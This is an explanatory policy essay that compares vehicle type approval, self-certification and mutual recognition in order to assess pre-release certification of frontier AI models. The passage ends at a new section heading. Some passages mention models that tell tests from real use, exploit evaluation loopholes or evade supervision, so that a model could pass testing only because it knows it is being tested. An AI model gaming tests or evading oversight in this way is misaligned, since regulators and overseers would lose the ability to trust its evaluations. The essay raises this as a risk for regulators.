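# Would type approval with mutual recognition work for frontier AI models?

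## What would it mean to type-approve an AI model?

Type approval is an authority's declaration, before sale, that a type of product meets a given regulation. In much of the world, a manufacturer cannot sell a new car or headlamp until a government body has examined and approved the design. A United Nations treaty, the 1958 Agreement, obliges states that apply a common vehicle regulation to accept one another's approvals under it. The United States instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and checks the vehicles afterwards, so there is no single worldwide system, as Connected Automated Driving notes in *Worldwide level*. Type-approving an AI model would mean that an authority examined and certified it before release, and that other countries accepted the certificate.

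### How a frontier model is made and released

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Some definitions also include danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. It uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities. Under the definition based on capability alone, an examiner would have to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous.

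An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units in a network. Training adjusts the weights until the model makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. Engineers do not write its behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software, and they still understand its inner workings poorly.

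To build a model, a developer first gathers data, largely from the internet, and filters it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves, until it meets their specification. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

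People rarely use the bare model. The developer connects it to a chat window, web search and other tools, and adds safeguards against harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with an interface and other components. After release, the developer keeps changing both the model and the system through further training and new connections to outside data.

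Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public or inside the company that built it. Outsiders know little about internal use. The public gets access in two main ways. In a remote service, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The developer can open such a service in dozens of countries on the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. Neither kind of release goes through customs, where officers could stop an unapproved car.

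### Four terms and a headlamp

*UN Regulation No 149* (2021), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's common rule on road lamps, states the aim for headlamps as "adequate illumination without dazzle" and sets limits on luminous intensity, in candela, at fixed angles. For one simple class of dipped headlamp, used on motorcycles and similar vehicles, the beam may reach at most 700 candela anywhere in a zone above the horizontal, to avoid blinding oncoming road users, and must reach at least 2,200 candela at a point just under one degree below the horizontal, to light the road.

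To get a lamp type-approved, the manufacturer applies to an approval authority, the government body that grants, amends and withdraws approvals. The manufacturer normally supplies drawings, a technical description and two samples. A technical service, a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, measures the samples. If they pass, the authority must grant the approval, and the lamps usually carry a circled E with the number of the approving country. The approval covers the type, so the authority does not test every lamp made afterwards. Changing the optical system or light source creates a new type, but the left and right lamps of a pair count as the same type.

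Self-certification is the manufacturer's own declaration that its product meets the rules, which the authority may check after sale begins. The treaty text from the United Nations (2016) describes it as certification "without any preliminary administrative control". American headlamps are sold this way because NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, does not approve vehicles or equipment. In a letter about LED headlamps, NHTSA (2024) explained that makers must certify conformity with the federal lamp standard, which sets minimum and maximum candela at specified test points. Type approval and self-certification both involve measuring a headlamp's light at set points, but they differ in who declares that the lamp conforms and when.

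Mutual recognition requires states to accept one another's approvals without further testing. According to *UNECE Type Approval*, a guidance page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, every other state that applies the relevant regulation accepts a British approval. A manufacturer whose headlamp has passed in Britain therefore does not repeat the tests in Japan or Germany if those countries apply the same regulation, but a state that does not apply it has no obligation to accept the approval.

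Conformity of production means checking that each unit made after approval matches the approved type. OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a question-and-answer paper from the international carmakers' association, explains that the authority assesses the factory's controls before granting approval and may return at any time. For lamps, it normally verifies those controls every two years. A lamp that an inspector picks at random may miss a prescribed value by up to 20 per cent and still pass, so the motorcycle beam needs only 1,760 candela at the point where the rule prescribes 2,200. The manufacturer must also report every change to the type, and the authority either accepts it or calls for a new test report.

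### The scheme in five steps

Applied to frontier models, the same arrangement would run as follows.

1. States agree a common regulation for models, containing both the requirements and the tests that show whether a model meets them.
2. A developer applies to one national approval authority.
3. Testers whom the authority has designated examine the model.
4. The other states accept the certificate without testing the model again.
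5. The authority checks that the deployed model stays as approved, while the states amend the regulation as technology moves.

Parts of this idea already have supporters. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for deployment in 2023, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that countries recognise each other's credible assessments where their requirements and methods are equivalent.

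Suppose a company has trained a model, M, in one country and plans to offer it in forty, including its own, as a chatbot and through an API. The weights will stay on the company's servers, at least at first. M can write software, answer advanced questions in chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. If all forty countries required their own approval, the company would have to prepare forty applications and let forty sets of testers probe the model before its release, each adding to the risk that its secrets leak.

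Under the scheme, the company files one application with its home authority. The authority sends M to a designated laboratory, which may be abroad. OICA notes that a vehicle authority may likewise designate an accredited laboratory in another member state. The testers might try to extract instructions for a chemical weapon, measure how well M breaks into computer networks, and look for signs that it evades supervision. If M meets the regulation, the authority certifies it, and the other thirty-nine states admit it on the basis of that certificate.

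States have settled several questions for the headlamp that remain open for M. There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's ability to help with a weapon, as the candela is for measuring a lamp's intensity. The lamp submitted for testing is the same kind of object as the lamp sold in the shop, but the company could submit either M's weights alone or the whole service with its filters and tools. "Before release" could mean before the public gets access or before the company's own staff start using M.

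The checks in step five would also be different for an AI model. A lamp factory makes many copies, and any of them may come out slightly wrong. The company can run every copy of M from identical weights, but it can also change those weights, or the filters around them, for all forty countries overnight. If it has published the weights, other people can change them too. Vehicle regulators face a milder version of this problem. Some Americans put LED bulbs that don't meet the federal standard in headlamps meant for other bulbs, and NHTSA acknowledges that it generally does not regulate what people do to their own vehicles.

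States routinely amend the lamp regulation, which is their part of step five. An Australian compilation of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 149* (2026) lists a new series of amendments that took effect in January 2023 and three supplements added between then and September 2024.

### What each side hopes for and fears

Mutual recognition is commercially attractive because one test could replace forty. Carmakers in the European Union once needed a separate approval from each member state. *Type Approval process*, a page from the Dutch approval authority RDW, calls that system cumbersome and time-consuming. A single European approval replaced it. OICA credits mutual recognition under the UN treaty with similar savings in time and cost. The company behind M might make the same savings if enough of its forty markets joined.

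Countries that import their AI also worry about losing access to it. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that unilateral British regulation could restrict access to technology developed overseas. A developer might well decide that one medium-sized market does not justify a separate examination. A certificate valid in forty countries would give it less reason to stay out, though it could still withhold M from all of them if it disliked the terms.

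Many governments want someone other than the developer to examine a model before its release. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Microsoft, itself a developer, also wants the law to require that governments test the most advanced models before release.

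Some of this testing already happens by agreement. The British government's AI Security Institute has spent three years evaluating frontier models in partnership with industry, and says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Such access can end. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but reversed that decision by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Under type approval, by contrast, the company could not offer M in the participating countries until it had submitted the model for examination.

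The obvious drawback is delay, since customers must wait while a model is tested and a rival in a country outside the scheme may release first. Anderljung and colleagues favoured government intervention but warned that regulators could stifle innovation and could also move too slowly for the technology. Governments disagree over which danger is greater. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Washington opposes international regulation on the grounds that it hinders innovation, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that good rules build the trust on which innovation depends.

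Slow rulemaking can delay a product, just as slow testing can. NHTSA (2022) had to amend the American lamp standard before manufacturers could certify headlamps with adaptive driving beams, which adjust their light to the traffic ahead. The manufacturers certify their own products and needed no approval, but they still had to wait for a rule that their lamps could meet.

Critics of approval also fear that a certificate would persuade people of more than the tests established. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. M might behave well in the laboratory only because it recognises that it is being tested. Even when a model doesn't game a test, the result covers only what the rule measures. In its letter to a campaigner who feared that LED headlamps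 harm people's health, NHTSA conceded that its standard limits peak luminance, one of the properties that worried him, only indirectly, through requirements such as those on intensity and colour.

Type approval could also come too late. The AI Security Institute observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, when the company may not yet have applied for approval. Mutual recognition would make a mistake more serious. If the home authority overlooked a dangerous capability in M, thirty-nine other states would admit the model without testing it again.

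## How does a vehicle get type approval?

Under the 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty, manufacturers mostly obtain approvals for parts and systems, and the approval of a whole vehicle builds on these. Headlamps, seat belts and replacement brake parts each have their own UN Regulation, but schedules to the Agreement set out the same steps from application to certificate for all of them. The current version, Revision 3, has been in force since 2017. Suppose a company has designed a new car headlamp and wants to sell it in several countries that apply the lamp regulation.

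### The application

According to the United Nations text, every UN Regulation must define the products it covers, the technical requirements, the test methods and the conditions for approval. Where appropriate, the requirements should specify performance and leave the design open. The lamp regulation's limits on light therefore give the company much freedom in how to meet them.

The company may submit the lamp in only one country, but it can choose any country that grants approvals under the regulation, even if its headquarters and factory are elsewhere. Read literally, the one-country rule also stops it from trying a second authority if the first refuses the lamp. The second authority can enforce this only if it can learn of the refusal, so each authority must give the others, on request, a list of the products it has turned down.

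The application includes an information document that describes the type in detail. According to OICA, one of the main changes in Revision 3 is that UN Regulations must include such a document, which standardises the paperwork. After approval, the authority compares later changes to the product with this document. The authority can ask for further information if it gives reasons.

### Choosing the worst case

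A type often comes in several variants, and testing all of them would be slow. Under the treaty, the authority instead applies "worst-casing", which means testing the variant likely to perform worst. For example, if a manufacturer sells a light and a heavy version of a seat on the same frame, the authority would pick the heavy one to test whether the frame holds in a crash. It must record its choice and the reasons.

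If the authority agrees, the manufacturer can also propose a special test unit that combines several of the least favourable features, even if it resembles nothing in the catalogue. If this unit passes, the milder variants should pass as well.

This reasoning holds only if engineers know beforehand which features make a test harder, as they usually do for a seat frame. To apply it to M, the imagined AI model, an authority would already have to know which combination of tools, settings and requests brings out the most dangerous behaviour, which is much of what testing M is meant to find out.

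If the regulation is unclear about a product and the authority has to make a significant interpretation, it must first consult the other approval authorities and give them fourteen days to reply.

### Who runs the tests

A technical service performs or supervises the tests, using the procedures and equipment specified in the regulation. The United Nations text divides technical services into four categories and assigns each an international standard. An organisation can belong to several categories.

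| Category | Work | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | Runs the approval tests in its own facilities | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing and calibration laboratories |
| B | Supervises approval tests at the manufacturer's site or a third party's | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies |
| C | Audits the manufacturer's procedures for keeping production true to the approved type | ISO/IEC 17021, for bodies that audit and certify management systems |
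| D | Tests or inspects production samples, or supervises this work | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies |

The headlamp could therefore go to a category A laboratory, or the company's own engineers could measure it while a category B inspector watched. In the second case, the inspector must first check that the company's test facilities and instruments meet the relevant requirements of the laboratory standard. The approval authority may also act as a technical service. Whoever does the work must be free from outside influence that could make them less impartial.

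Before a laboratory takes on this work, the approval authority or an accreditation body must assess it. The assessors review its documents, visit its premises and, where relevant, watch its staff at work elsewhere. If they find shortcomings, the laboratory must explain how and when it will correct them. The approval authority then decides whether to designate the laboratory, and for which regulations. The assessors must review their report at least every three years, and a laboratory that fails to correct its shortcomings can lose its designation.

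The state also has to notify the secretariat of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) about the laboratory before the laboratory can test for UN approvals. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2025) points to an online register of authorities and technical services. Several states may designate the same laboratory, so a manufacturer may get the same testers even if it chooses a different authority.

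A manufacturer can act as its own technical service, but only for category A tests and only under regulations that provide for it. Its laboratory must hold formal accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, whereas an outside laboratory need only comply with the standard. Auditors independent of the laboratory's work must assess it. The duty of impartiality also applies, though it is hard to meet when the laboratory's employer wants the product to pass. The approval authority still decides whether to grant approval, but it relies on the applicant's own measurements. An AI regulation could similarly accept tests by a developer's own staff, provided that outsiders had accredited the staff.

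Besides measurements, some newer vehicle regulations require the manufacturer to run a sound process, for example for managing software updates, and a technical service to audit it. In March 2026 the parties to the treaty voted to make ISO/IEC 17021 compulsory for technical services that carry out such audits, by 35 votes to none according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025), a web page that tracks the proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' *Revision 3 to the 1958 Agreement* says the change concerns audits under UN Regulations 155, 156 and 157, on cybersecurity, software updates and automated lane keeping. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment of Schedule 2 to the Agreement* gives 11 March 2026 as the date of conclusion but no date of entry into force.

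### Replacing a test with a simulation

Revision 3 also introduced virtual testing. If the regulation allows it, the manufacturer can ask to replace a physical test with a computer simulation. The manufacturer supplies a mathematical model that reflects the complexity of the product, and the data and assumptions about the loads on the product.

The manufacturer or the technical service must compare the simulation's results with those of physical tests, show that they are comparable and submit a validation report to the authority. If a later change to the mathematical model or the software could invalidate the report, the authority must be told and may demand a new validation. In later factory checks, an inspector who picks samples at random may use only physical tests.

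### The certificate and its number

After the tests, the technical service reports the measured values to the authority. The authority keeps a file that contains the test report, the information document, the choice of worst case and any significant interpretation of the regulation. The file must also record the basis and date of the initial factory assessment. Another state that applies the regulation can ask for the information used to make the decision.

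The certificate carries a number in four parts, separated by asterisks. The United Nations text gives the example E4\*58R00/00\*0004\*02, which breaks down as follows.

- **E4** stands for the Netherlands, which granted the approval.
- **58R00/00** refers to UN Regulation 58, which covers the guards that stop cars from sliding under the back of a lorry. The first pair of zeros means that no series of amendments applies, and the second pair that no supplement does. The approval therefore rests on the regulation in its original version.
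- **0004** marks the fourth approval that the Netherlands issued under this regulation.
- **02** means that the Netherlands has extended the approval twice. The number of the original certificate ended in 00.

Four digits allow only 9,999 approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *IWVTA* (2018) reports a proposal to allow up to six digits in the third part, and the United Nations records that an amendment to the numbering schedule took effect in 2020.

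The number identifies the approval and the version of the rules it was granted under, but it does not show how well the product performed. A headlamp that only just meets the limits gets the same kind of number as one that meets them easily, and only the test report shows the difference.

### When the product changes

Suppose the company redesigns part of its headlamp a year later. If the redesign changes any details in the information document, the company must report this without delay to the authority that approved the lamp. It cannot take the change to another country, because only the state that issued the approval can amend that approval. That state then decides how to treat the change.

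The authority can treat the change as a "revision" if it is unlikely to appreciably harm safety or environmental performance and the lamp still meets the regulation. Moving a screw hole in the housing might qualify. The authority issues corrected pages for the file, marked with the date and the nature of the change, and the approval number stays the same.

The amendment becomes an "extension" if the authority needs further tests or inspections. For instance, the laboratory could have to test the lamp again after a change that might alter the beam. An extension is also necessary if the change affects the main form the authority uses to notify other states of the approval, or if the company wants approval under a later series of amendments to the regulation, in which case the lamp has to meet the later requirements. Each extension raises the final part of the approval number by one.

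The treaty has no comparable test for when a new approval is needed. The state may decide, in consultation with the manufacturer, that one is "necessary". In practice, much depends on how the regulation defines a type, since each type needs its own application. Giving the headlamp a new optical system would therefore require a new application.

When the authority confirms or refuses an amendment, it must notify the other states that apply the regulation. Those states do not vote on the amendment or repeat the assessment.

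The company must report changes only to what the information document records. If the form asks for the lens shape but not the screw supplier, the company can switch suppliers without telling anyone, as long as the lamps still match the approved type. Whoever drafts the form therefore has considerable influence over how closely the authority can follow a product. An information document for M might record the weights, the filters and the tools that M can use, and the developer could change anything left out without notice.

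### From parts to a whole vehicle

The headlamp's approval covers only the headlamp, which could still dazzle other drivers if a carmaker mounted it too high or pointed it in the wrong direction. The authority therefore also approves the vehicle for how its lamps are installed, under a second regulation, *UN Regulation No 48* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The lamp maker obtains the first approval, and the carmaker obtains the second.

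A whole-vehicle approval combines the approvals already granted for a vehicle's parts. The carmaker does not have to repeat the tests on each approved part, but the authority must check anything the earlier approvals did not cover. The treaty specifically mentions the assembly of the complete vehicle as a subject for the factory assessment. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, UN approvals mainly cover systems and components, and manufacturers can use them towards whole-vehicle approval in Great Britain and the European Union.

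The UN system also has a whole-vehicle approval for passenger cars, under UN Regulation 0. VDA's *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, a page from the German carmakers' association, describes two forms. A universal approval certifies that the car meets all the requirements at the highest level, while a limited one covers fewer requirements and gets more limited recognition. A state that applies Regulation 0 must accept approvals at the highest level of the regulation's latest version, but need not accept others. VDA presents the limited form as a way to attract developing countries that cannot yet apply every regulation in full.

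So far the international version has not replaced the regional ones. In January 2024 the Vehicle Certification Agency said it had limited practical application in global markets. States were still working on it in November 2025, when UNECE put a proposal for an eighth series of amendments to Regulation 0 on the agenda of WP.29, the UN forum where states negotiate vehicle regulations. The slow progress suggests that states can agree more easily on rules for a part, such as a lamp, than for a whole car, although even the whole-car scheme starts from parts for which they already have common tests.

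### What the certificate asserts

Under the treaty's definition, the authority declares that a type "conforms to the requirements of the given UN Regulation". The manufacturer then certifies that each product it puts on the market is identical to the approved one. Neither declares that the product is safe in general.

Whole-vehicle approval has many more requirements than headlamp approval, but it too can miss hazards they don't cover. The requirements also don't aim to remove all risk. Under the United Nations text, states are to consider available technologies, costs and benefits when they write the requirements, so a product that passes meets a level of safety that states judged achievable and worth the cost.

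The certificate also refers to a particular version of the regulation. The Dutch approval in the treaty's example was granted under the original text of Regulation 58, so it does not show that the guard would meet any stricter requirements that states adopted later.

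## How does self-certification work, and which system is safer?

If the headlamp company also wants to sell in the United States, it certifies the lamp itself instead of applying to an authority. It may have to redesign the lamp first, because European and American lighting rules are incompatible, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, a table from the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads. NHTSA, the American regulator, may later buy one of the lamps and test it.

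### Before the sale

The American rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, several dozen in all, which cover subjects such as lamps, child seats and roof strength. Like a UN Regulation, each sets performance requirements and the tests that show whether a product meets them.

NHTSA gives its test laboratories step-by-step procedures, which manufacturers may use as a guide. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office last revised in 2013, passing these tests does not guarantee compliance. The procedures may omit some of a standard's requirements or use milder conditions, and the agency can change them without notice. NHTSA therefore prefers that manufacturers test more stringently than the procedures require.

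The law requires a manufacturer to take "reasonable care" when it certifies a product. The manufacturer must also send NHTSA some information before the sale. Carmakers call this paperwork extensive in the American Automotive Policy Council's *Comments on the Australian Design Rules Harmonisation Review 2024-25* (2025), a submission on behalf of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. But most of the items the submission lists, such as the rules for vehicle identification numbers, identify the company and its products.

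The United States applies both self-certification and prior approval to the same car. Manufacturers certify the brakes themselves, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the car meets the emissions rules before they may sell it.

### After the sale

Each year NHTSA chooses vehicles to test and buys them from dealers, so that it gets the same product as any customer. Independent laboratories test them under contract. If a vehicle appears to fail, the manufacturer may examine it, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then analyse the data, and the agency may tell the manufacturer that it should recall the vehicles. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision of noncompliance, hold a public hearing and issue a final decision.

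NHTSA tests few vehicles. By the American Automotive Policy Council's count, it bought 46 for testing in 2021, when manufacturers offered 34 new models. Even so, compliance tests led to recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and items of equipment between 2022 and early 2025, according to NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025).

A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, for instance if a part that no standard covers tends to break. Manufacturers must therefore report defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA's investigators look for patterns in crash data, early-warning reports from companies and about 80,000 consumer complaints a year. They opened 98 investigations in 2023 and 2024 combined. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about safety recalls they carry out abroad.

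### Recalls, penalties and lawsuits

When a manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaches a standard, it must file a recall report and notify the owners. Dealers then repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Of these, 649 were for defects and 242 for breaches of standards. Testing the vehicles against the standards, before or after sale, would not necessarily have revealed the defects.

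Carmakers point out that they start most recalls themselves. NHTSA classifies only 102 of the 2025 recalls as "influenced", presumably by its own inquiries, but those 102 covered about half of the recalled vehicles. The agency therefore seems to matter most in the largest recalls.

A recall does not repair every car. For recalls issued in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4 per cent. Rates are lower for tyres, child seats and other equipment, mainly because states register vehicles, which makes their owners easier to find. Software updates can make repairs easier. For about 4.4 million vehicles recalled in 2025, an over-the-air update provided all or part of the remedy.

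NHTSA can also seek civil penalties. It imposed the largest, $200 million, on the airbag maker Takata in November 2015, according to The National (2024). The second largest, $165 million, followed in November 2024, when NHTSA found that Ford had been too slow to recall vehicles with defective rearview cameras and had supplied inaccurate or incomplete information. Ford had to pay $65 million upfront and spend $45 million on improving its compliance, and the other $55 million was deferred. Ford also accepted at least three years of independent oversight and had to review all its recalls from the previous three years.

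Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, almost twice the previous annual record of 77 (Fox Business, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*, 2025). The count alone does not show whether Ford's cars had become worse or the penalty had made the company look harder for faults and report them sooner.

Finally, people injured by a defective car can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, even if the car met federal safety standards. A manufacturer that certifies carelessly therefore risks lawsuits as well as penalties and the cost of repairs.

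### Trust first or verify first

The American Automotive Policy Council dislikes the term "self-certification" and calls the American system "trust-but verify". It calls type approval "verify-but-trust", because the authority checks the vehicle first and relies on the manufacturer afterwards. It argues that the American system is harder to cheat because NHTSA buys its own test vehicles, whereas under type approval the manufacturer supplies them and could prepare them specially. The council cites a scandal at Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker, where investigators found decades of abuse in safety testing and certification, affecting more than 60 models.

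Buying cars from dealers is an advantage, but the council overstates it in saying that such cheating would be impossible in America. A manufacturer could falsify its own certification tests there too, and NHTSA would find out only if it happened to buy the affected model and run the relevant test. The council also credits American monitoring with exposing Volkswagen's emissions fraud, but the EPA had approved those cars before sale, so the case is better evidence for checks after sale than for self-certification.

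CSES's *Fitness Check of the Legal Framework for the Type-Approval of Motor Vehicles* (2013), a review for the European Commission, found no support for the American system of self-certification. It drew on 77 interviews and a survey of national authorities, manufacturers and technical services. The prevailing view was that self-certification would create much more uncertainty, require many more market checks and bring a higher risk of litigation, with high insurance costs. Most of those surveyed had built their work around type approval, so some preference for it is unsurprising. But the manufacturers did not ask for self-certification either, even though it would have spared them the approval process.

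One reason may be that approval costs large carmakers relatively little. CSES put the administrative cost, including tests, fees and staff, at €0.7–1 million per model, a small fraction of the cost of meeting the requirements themselves. Small makers of trailers or special vehicles had lower administrative costs, at €50,000–150,000, but these often exceeded the cost of meeting the requirements.

CSES also found weaknesses in Europe's checks after sale. Countries applied different criteria for recalls, so one might recall a vehicle that another did not. Recalls could be particularly slow when a different country had approved the vehicle. A system that focuses on checks before sale still needs a way to deal with the faults those checks miss.

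Supporters of self-certification also argue that delay can lead to deaths. *Steering Towards Safety* (Reiferson, 2023), a student article on self-driving cars, cites a projection by Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney that slowing the cars' deployment by 5 per cent would cause 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years. The projection assumes that self-driving cars will be much safer than human drivers, which an approval authority would want to establish. Reiferson also discusses legal scholar Spencer Mathews's counterargument that approval could increase public confidence and so speed up adoption. As a compromise, he proposes keeping self-certification but having manufacturers report their internal tests to the regulator before sale.

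### What road deaths can show

The death figures appear to favour Europe. The American figures below come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). For the European Union, the 2024 total comes from the European Commission, and the 2025 total and the change since 2019 come from ETSC's *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (2026). The EU's ten-year change is a Eurostat figure cited in The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop 2.2% but disparities remain stark between nations* (2026).

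| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths in 2024 | 39,254 | 19,940 |
| Road deaths in 2025 (preliminary) | 36,640 | 19,400 |
| Change from 2014 to 2024 | +20% | −17% |
| Change from 2019 to 2025 | +1% | −15% |

The United States had roughly 115 road deaths per million inhabitants in 2024, and the EU had 44. US road deaths fell by 6.7 per cent in 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) reports a further fall of 4.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

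These totals are very weak evidence about certification, because death rates vary widely among places that share a system. In 2024 Mississippi had 1.82 deaths per 100 million miles driven and Massachusetts had 0.59, though the same federal rules apply to cars sold in both states. Within the EU, Romania had 78 deaths per million inhabitants and Sweden had 20, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics 2024*. American road deaths also rose by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2021 while the certification system stayed the same.

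Other causes can easily hide any effect of certification. Americans drive more miles per person than Europeans, often in larger vehicles, and the two regions have different roads, speeds and policing. Smart Cities Dive (2026) cites research that attributes tens of thousands of American deaths to speeding, distraction and aggressive driving. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025, but major safety goals at risk* (2026) reports that car occupants made up only 44 per cent of those killed in Europe in 2024. Many of the others were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whose safety depends heavily on streets and drivers as well as on car design. Even within Europe, CSES could not determine how much vehicle rules had contributed to the falling death toll.

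Comparing the cars themselves is more informative. A 2016 study for the European Commission, cited by the American Automotive Policy Council, found that cars in the two markets offered broadly equivalent safety in frontal and side crashes, and that most exceeded the legal requirements by a wide margin. If so, something other than certification, such as competition over safety ratings, probably explains much of their performance. The study did not settle whether they were equally good at avoiding crashes or protecting pedestrians.

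To isolate the effect of certification, researchers would have to buy cars at random in both markets and test them against the same requirements. Recall counts can't replace these tests because they depend on both how many defects exist and how many are found. The council says that the EU has far fewer recalls and takes this as proof that Americans are better at finding defects, but it could also mean that EU cars have fewer defects.

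### How strict the rule is, and who checks it

People who compare the two systems often confuse what a standard requires with who certifies compliance. ETSC's table shows that the EU requires several safety features that the United States does not, including speed assistance, emergency lane keeping and protection for pedestrians' heads and legs. The table is meant to list European requirements missing in the United States, so it cannot show which side is stricter overall. These gaps also do not result from self-certification, because NHTSA could adopt a pedestrian-protection standard and let manufacturers certify that they meet it.

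The United States doesn't require prior approval for cars, but its rule on automatic emergency braking may end up stricter than the EU's. The EU has required the technology in new cars since July 2024, while the American requirement will apply only from September 2029, if it survives a court case. According to ETSC, however, the American standard is more stringent.

A government can also postpone a rule without changing who certifies. The EU has required rear seat-belt reminders since September 2021. NHTSA planned to require them from September 2027 but delayed this by a year after the industry asked for more time, according to the law firm Covington (2026). States drafting an AI treaty would likewise have to choose both what to require and who certifies compliance. They could agree on strict requirements for M, the imagined AI model, and let its developer certify compliance, or they could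 create an approval authority but give it very few requirements to check.

### What self-certification depends on

A manufacturer can certify only against a rule clear enough that both it and the regulator can test compliance. The headlamp standard is clear enough because anyone with the right equipment can measure candela. NHTSA acknowledges that some new vehicle technologies may reach the road without full testing or an applicable standard. It then has to rely on its power over defects, and usually has to wait for evidence of danger before using it. If the rule for M required only that a model be "safe", its developer could sign the certificate in good faith and an inspector could disagree, and no test could show who was right.

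The regulator also needs the money, staff and skill to check what companies certify. NHTSA spent $14.8 million on its compliance programme in 2024 and requested $8.5 million for 2026, although it asked for more money to investigate defects. Its staff fell from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, and its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* projects 544, partly because some support work is moving to its parent department, the Department of Transportation (DOT). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in NHTSA's Training and Guidance* had already reported a lack of formal training and clear guidance on enforcing the standards. An AI regulator could copy NHTSA's method by testing M through an ordinary paid account, without telling the developer. But it would need specialists who could recognise dangerous behaviour, and it could test only the public service, not a version the company used internally.

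Self-certification also works only if companies expect a false certificate to cost more than it saves. Ford's shares fell only 0.1 per cent on the day of its $165 million penalty, according to The National, so the fine alone probably worried investors little. Recalls, lawsuits and damage to a brand can cost a carmaker much more, but they deter a company only if someone is likely to discover the fault and trace it to the company. Both are fairly easy with a broken brake, but harder when a criminal has used a model's advice among many other sources.

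Finally, self-certification suits harms that a company can correct before they grow too large. A defective car usually hurts a few people at a time, so investigators can notice a pattern and order a repair before most of the other cars fail. Even then, some people are hurt before the defect is found, and the repairs can take months. If M runs only on its developer's servers, the developer could withdraw it far faster than a carmaker can repair a million vehicles. It could not withdraw published weights, and there is no register of who has them. Switching M off also would not undo the harm if it had already helped someone make a biological weapon.

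## When do vehicle regulators accept one another's approvals?

Vehicle regulators mostly accept one another's approvals only where their states apply the same regulation. Where they do, Article 3 of the 1958 Agreement bars each state from requiring further tests, documents, certificates or markings, and obliges it to treat the product as meeting the corresponding part of its national law. Japan must therefore accept a headlamp approved by the Dutch authority even if Japanese officials would have run the test differently.

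### What a state agrees to accept

A state can join the treaty and apply only some of its regulations, or none. Under the United Nations text, a new member declares on joining which existing regulations it will not apply. A regulation adopted later binds every party that has not notified the UN of its disagreement or its intention not to apply it. If a state that stayed out later decides to apply a regulation, it takes effect there on the sixtieth day after the state notifies the UN.

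A state that applies a UN regulation can keep its own rules, as long as it accepts a UN approval as an alternative. For example, it can keep a different national lamp standard for companies that prefer it.

The duty to accept approvals normally covers only the latest version of a regulation. If the states tighten the limit on glare, for example, the amendment can set a date until which they must all still accept lamps approved under the old limit. After that date, an authority may keep granting approvals under the old version, but each of the other states decides whether to accept them.

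A state can stop applying a regulation on one year's notice, and during that year it must keep accepting approvals under the version that applied to it when it gave notice. Approvals the state has already granted remain valid, so it must keep supervising the factories and processing extensions. Leaving the whole treaty also takes twelve months, and the departing state's approvals last another twelve, which gives manufacturers time to find a new authority.

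### When an approved product fails

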